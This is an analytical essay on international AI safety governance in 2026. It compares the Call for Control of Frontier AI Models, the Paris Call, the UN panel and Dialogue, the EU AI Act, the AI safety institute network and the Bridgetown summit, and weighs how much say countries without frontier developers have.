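The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models began on 21 September with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of Finland. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues. Of the original 20 countries, 11 were European and only two, Kenya and South Africa, were African. None were low-income or from Latin America or the Caribbean.

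In the text that Finland's president published, the leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model's abilities pass a threshold.

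Such an institution would do the most for countries without developers. Nobody now has to tell Kenya's government that a new model can help someone make a pathogen. If the institution called states together when such a model was found, Kenya would get a warning, and perhaps a chance to object while the model was still in testing. But exploring the idea does not commit any country to creating the institution. None of the first 20 countries has a frontier developer to regulate either, so the leaders can make testing mandatory only for models that companies want to sell in their markets. The 20 included Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, so a threat to keep untested models out could be serious if they acted together. The leaders did not mention compensation.

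#### The Paris Call

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Security, which came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included Japan's Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

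Only some frontier developers have signed the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but many of the other signatories make smaller or more specialised models, such as Synthesia's video avatars. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and neither had China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

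The developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to decline. They also promise a way to shut down models within their control, even during training. Unlike with Mottley's kill switch, the developer would decide when to shut a model down, and Barbados could only ask. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without a limit, a company can disclose that its model is dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its promise.

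Countries without developers would benefit somewhat if the signatories followed through. The signatories promise to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to build a public repository for them, according to the text on Government.nl. A regulator in Sierra Leone could then compare two models without testing either. The signatories also back rapid alerts about serious incidents, though they only agree to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

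The declaration comes closer to offering redress than the Norwegian-Finnish call does. In it, policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The same sentence gives a second purpose, "to provide AI companies with legal certainty". A clear rule would help victims who now do not know whom to sue. But a low cap on damages would also give companies certainty, so a country that signs should ask which kind of rule the other signatories intend.

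#### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN bodies give countries without frontier developers the strongest voice. According to the United Nations, these bodies grew out of an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 and two agreements that UN members adopted in 2024. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, then created both the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Of the panel's 40 members, 36 come from countries without a frontier developer, including eight from Africa and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United States and China have two each.

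The members serve as individuals, however, and may not recommend policies. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* sets out the Dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Developers can ignore both. Other countries get evidence that neither a company nor a developer's government controls, and a yearly chance to discuss it.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest inexpensive changes. They want a formal channel between the panel's scientists and the diplomats before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and a trust fund for poorer delegations, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate panel. The fund would help because a seat is of little use to a government that can't afford flights or advisers.

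#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds developers more firmly than anything else in the table. Developers of the most capable models on the EU market must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million.

None of the 27 countries that adopted the law has a frontier developer, assuming Mistral falls just short. A country without its own developers can therefore bind foreign ones, but it needs a market that the companies don't want to lose. The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off customers.

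Countries outside the EU get some of the law's benefits. If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission, it will probably sell the same model in Kenya. But it could use different filters there, and the law gives it little reason to test them in Swahili. It could also keep a model out of Europe and avoid the duties. Kenyans have no vote on changes to the law, and the fines don't go to victims.

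#### The network of AI safety institutes

The network began with a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) reproduces the statement, which ten rich countries and the European Union backed. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

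The institutes can't order a developer to do anything, and what they may test usually depends on agreements with the companies. They help other countries by producing methods that anyone can copy, such as those from the joint test in ten languages. Taking part in that test gave Kenya more of a voice than Malawi, which isn't a member, but clearly less than Singapore.

### The Bridgetown summit

Unusually, a small country without developers co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The UN had expected about 150 people in Bridgetown and online, but 谭 reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. According to Global Issues, the United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts too. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and gave one of the roundtables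 to access, inclusion and language.

At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework. According to allAfrica, he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put the rest into practice. He also wants countries to use the same terms and to learn from one another's serious accidents and near misses.

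Gill stressed beforehand that the framework is "not a treaty" and not regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements, and no developer would have to follow it. A voluntary text can still influence developers when buyers adopt it. If 40 small countries each wrote their own safety test into government contracts, a developer might decide that none of those contracts was worth the trouble. If all 40 asked for the same test, the developer could do it once and send everyone the result.

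The timetable is uncertain. Guterres asked governments to finish the framework within a year, but so far he has only called on them to begin discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will decide how hard to push. The Dialogue in May is an obvious place to start.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit instead issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. According to Xinhua, Mottley told reporters that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

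The most concrete proposal was for shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models. Ten servers with eight top-end chips each might cost about $4 million, or roughly $270,000 for each of the 15 members of the Caribbean Community. The region could use them to run downloaded models for its ministries and test those models in Caribbean creoles, but not to train a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips. As with a shared response team, the members would have to agree beforehand who gets to use the chips first in an emergency.

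Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. If it raised $3 billion a year and divided the money equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. A round-the-clock incident desk at $500,000 a year would use about 2% of that. Raising the money is the hard part. If contributions are voluntary, countries won't have to pay according to either column of the earlier table, and pledges can fall far short, as they have for the climate loss and damage fund.

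According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport and communications ministry, whose minister Lulu Ranne attended, summed up the summit as a call for human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly. Guterres wanted people to remember that AI can't advance faster than the capacity to control its safety, and that it must reduce inequality. He also said in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, a fairer split between governments would solve only part of the problem, because even the American government depends on those companies for much of what it knows about AI.

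Barbados helped set the agenda, so the summit gave countries without developers more of a say than most such meetings do. The discussion of benefits and burdens produced requests for money. Redress came up because someone asked Mottley about a hacked bank, and her answer commits no one else.

### Small clubs or everyone

Supporters of small clubs argue first that they act faster. Macron's guests agreed on the Paris Call at one meeting. The UN's advisory body began work in October 2023, and its successor, the scientific panel, delivered a first report 33 months later, in July 2026. If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, it grew by a factor of about 25 to 300 over those 33 months.

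Large groups are slow partly because any member can delay an agreement. If each of 193 countries had an independent 1% chance of blocking a text that needed everyone's consent, the chance that nobody blocked it would be about 14%. For two countries, it would be about 98%. The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, but its resolutions generally don't bind anyone, and outvoting the United States or China wouldn't change what their companies build.

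The stronger argument is that only the governments of developer countries can inspect a laboratory, delay a release or take away a company's chips. On this view, Norway and Kenya should want the United States and China to reach a deal as soon as possible, even without them. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in Moscow in under two weeks, and people everywhere then breathed in less fallout.

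An agreement among fewer countries isn't necessarily stricter. The American and Chinese governments form the smallest possible group, and they have published no limit on any developer. The New Delhi declaration had 86 signatories, including both governments, and contained no concrete commitment to regulate. The AI Act is different because the EU has courts and can impose fines.

Critics of clubs also doubt that the members would choose the right level of safety. As in the earlier example of a race to superintelligence, a developer country may accept risks that other countries would refuse. Its officials can do this without being selfish, by putting their own citizens' gains and losses first, as voters expect. The best reason for giving outsiders a say is what they stand to lose, whereas appeals to legitimacy often rest only on the idea that people prefer being consulted to being ignored.

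In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that individual countries struggle to constrain AI alone but cannot escape its effects, and they want the UN at the centre of a global system. Most contributors to the report work at Chinese institutions, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and the report criticises the kind of export controls that China faces, so its preference for the UN suits the Chinese government.

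A country that had no part in making a rule, and gets nothing from it, has good reason to welcome a company that wants to avoid it. India, Brazil and the Gulf states can offer such companies data centres. For now, the United States can prevent much of this by refusing to license chip exports, whether or not the host country agrees. It cannot control models that people have already downloaded in this way, so enforcing rules on those would require willing police and courts in many countries.

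The Montreal Protocol suggests how an international agreement can gain members. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members added a fund to cover those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. The members also restricted trade with non-members, which gave countries another reason to join.

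That combination would suit AI fairly well, with loss of market access as the penalty and computing power, test results and money as the reward. The first step would be harder than it was in 1987, partly because neither the United States nor China has a substitute for frontier AI. In 1987 the United States was the largest producer of the chemicals and wanted the treaty, and its chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell.

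If the US and China make a deal, other countries could ask for a few seats without making it unmanageable. The G20 did something similar in 2023 when it admitted the African Union as a full member. One seat shared by 55 countries would give each of them little influence, and Malawi would first have to persuade the rest of Africa to support its position. But Malawi would hear about a proposed rule before the text was final, which it can't expect from the US-China talks.
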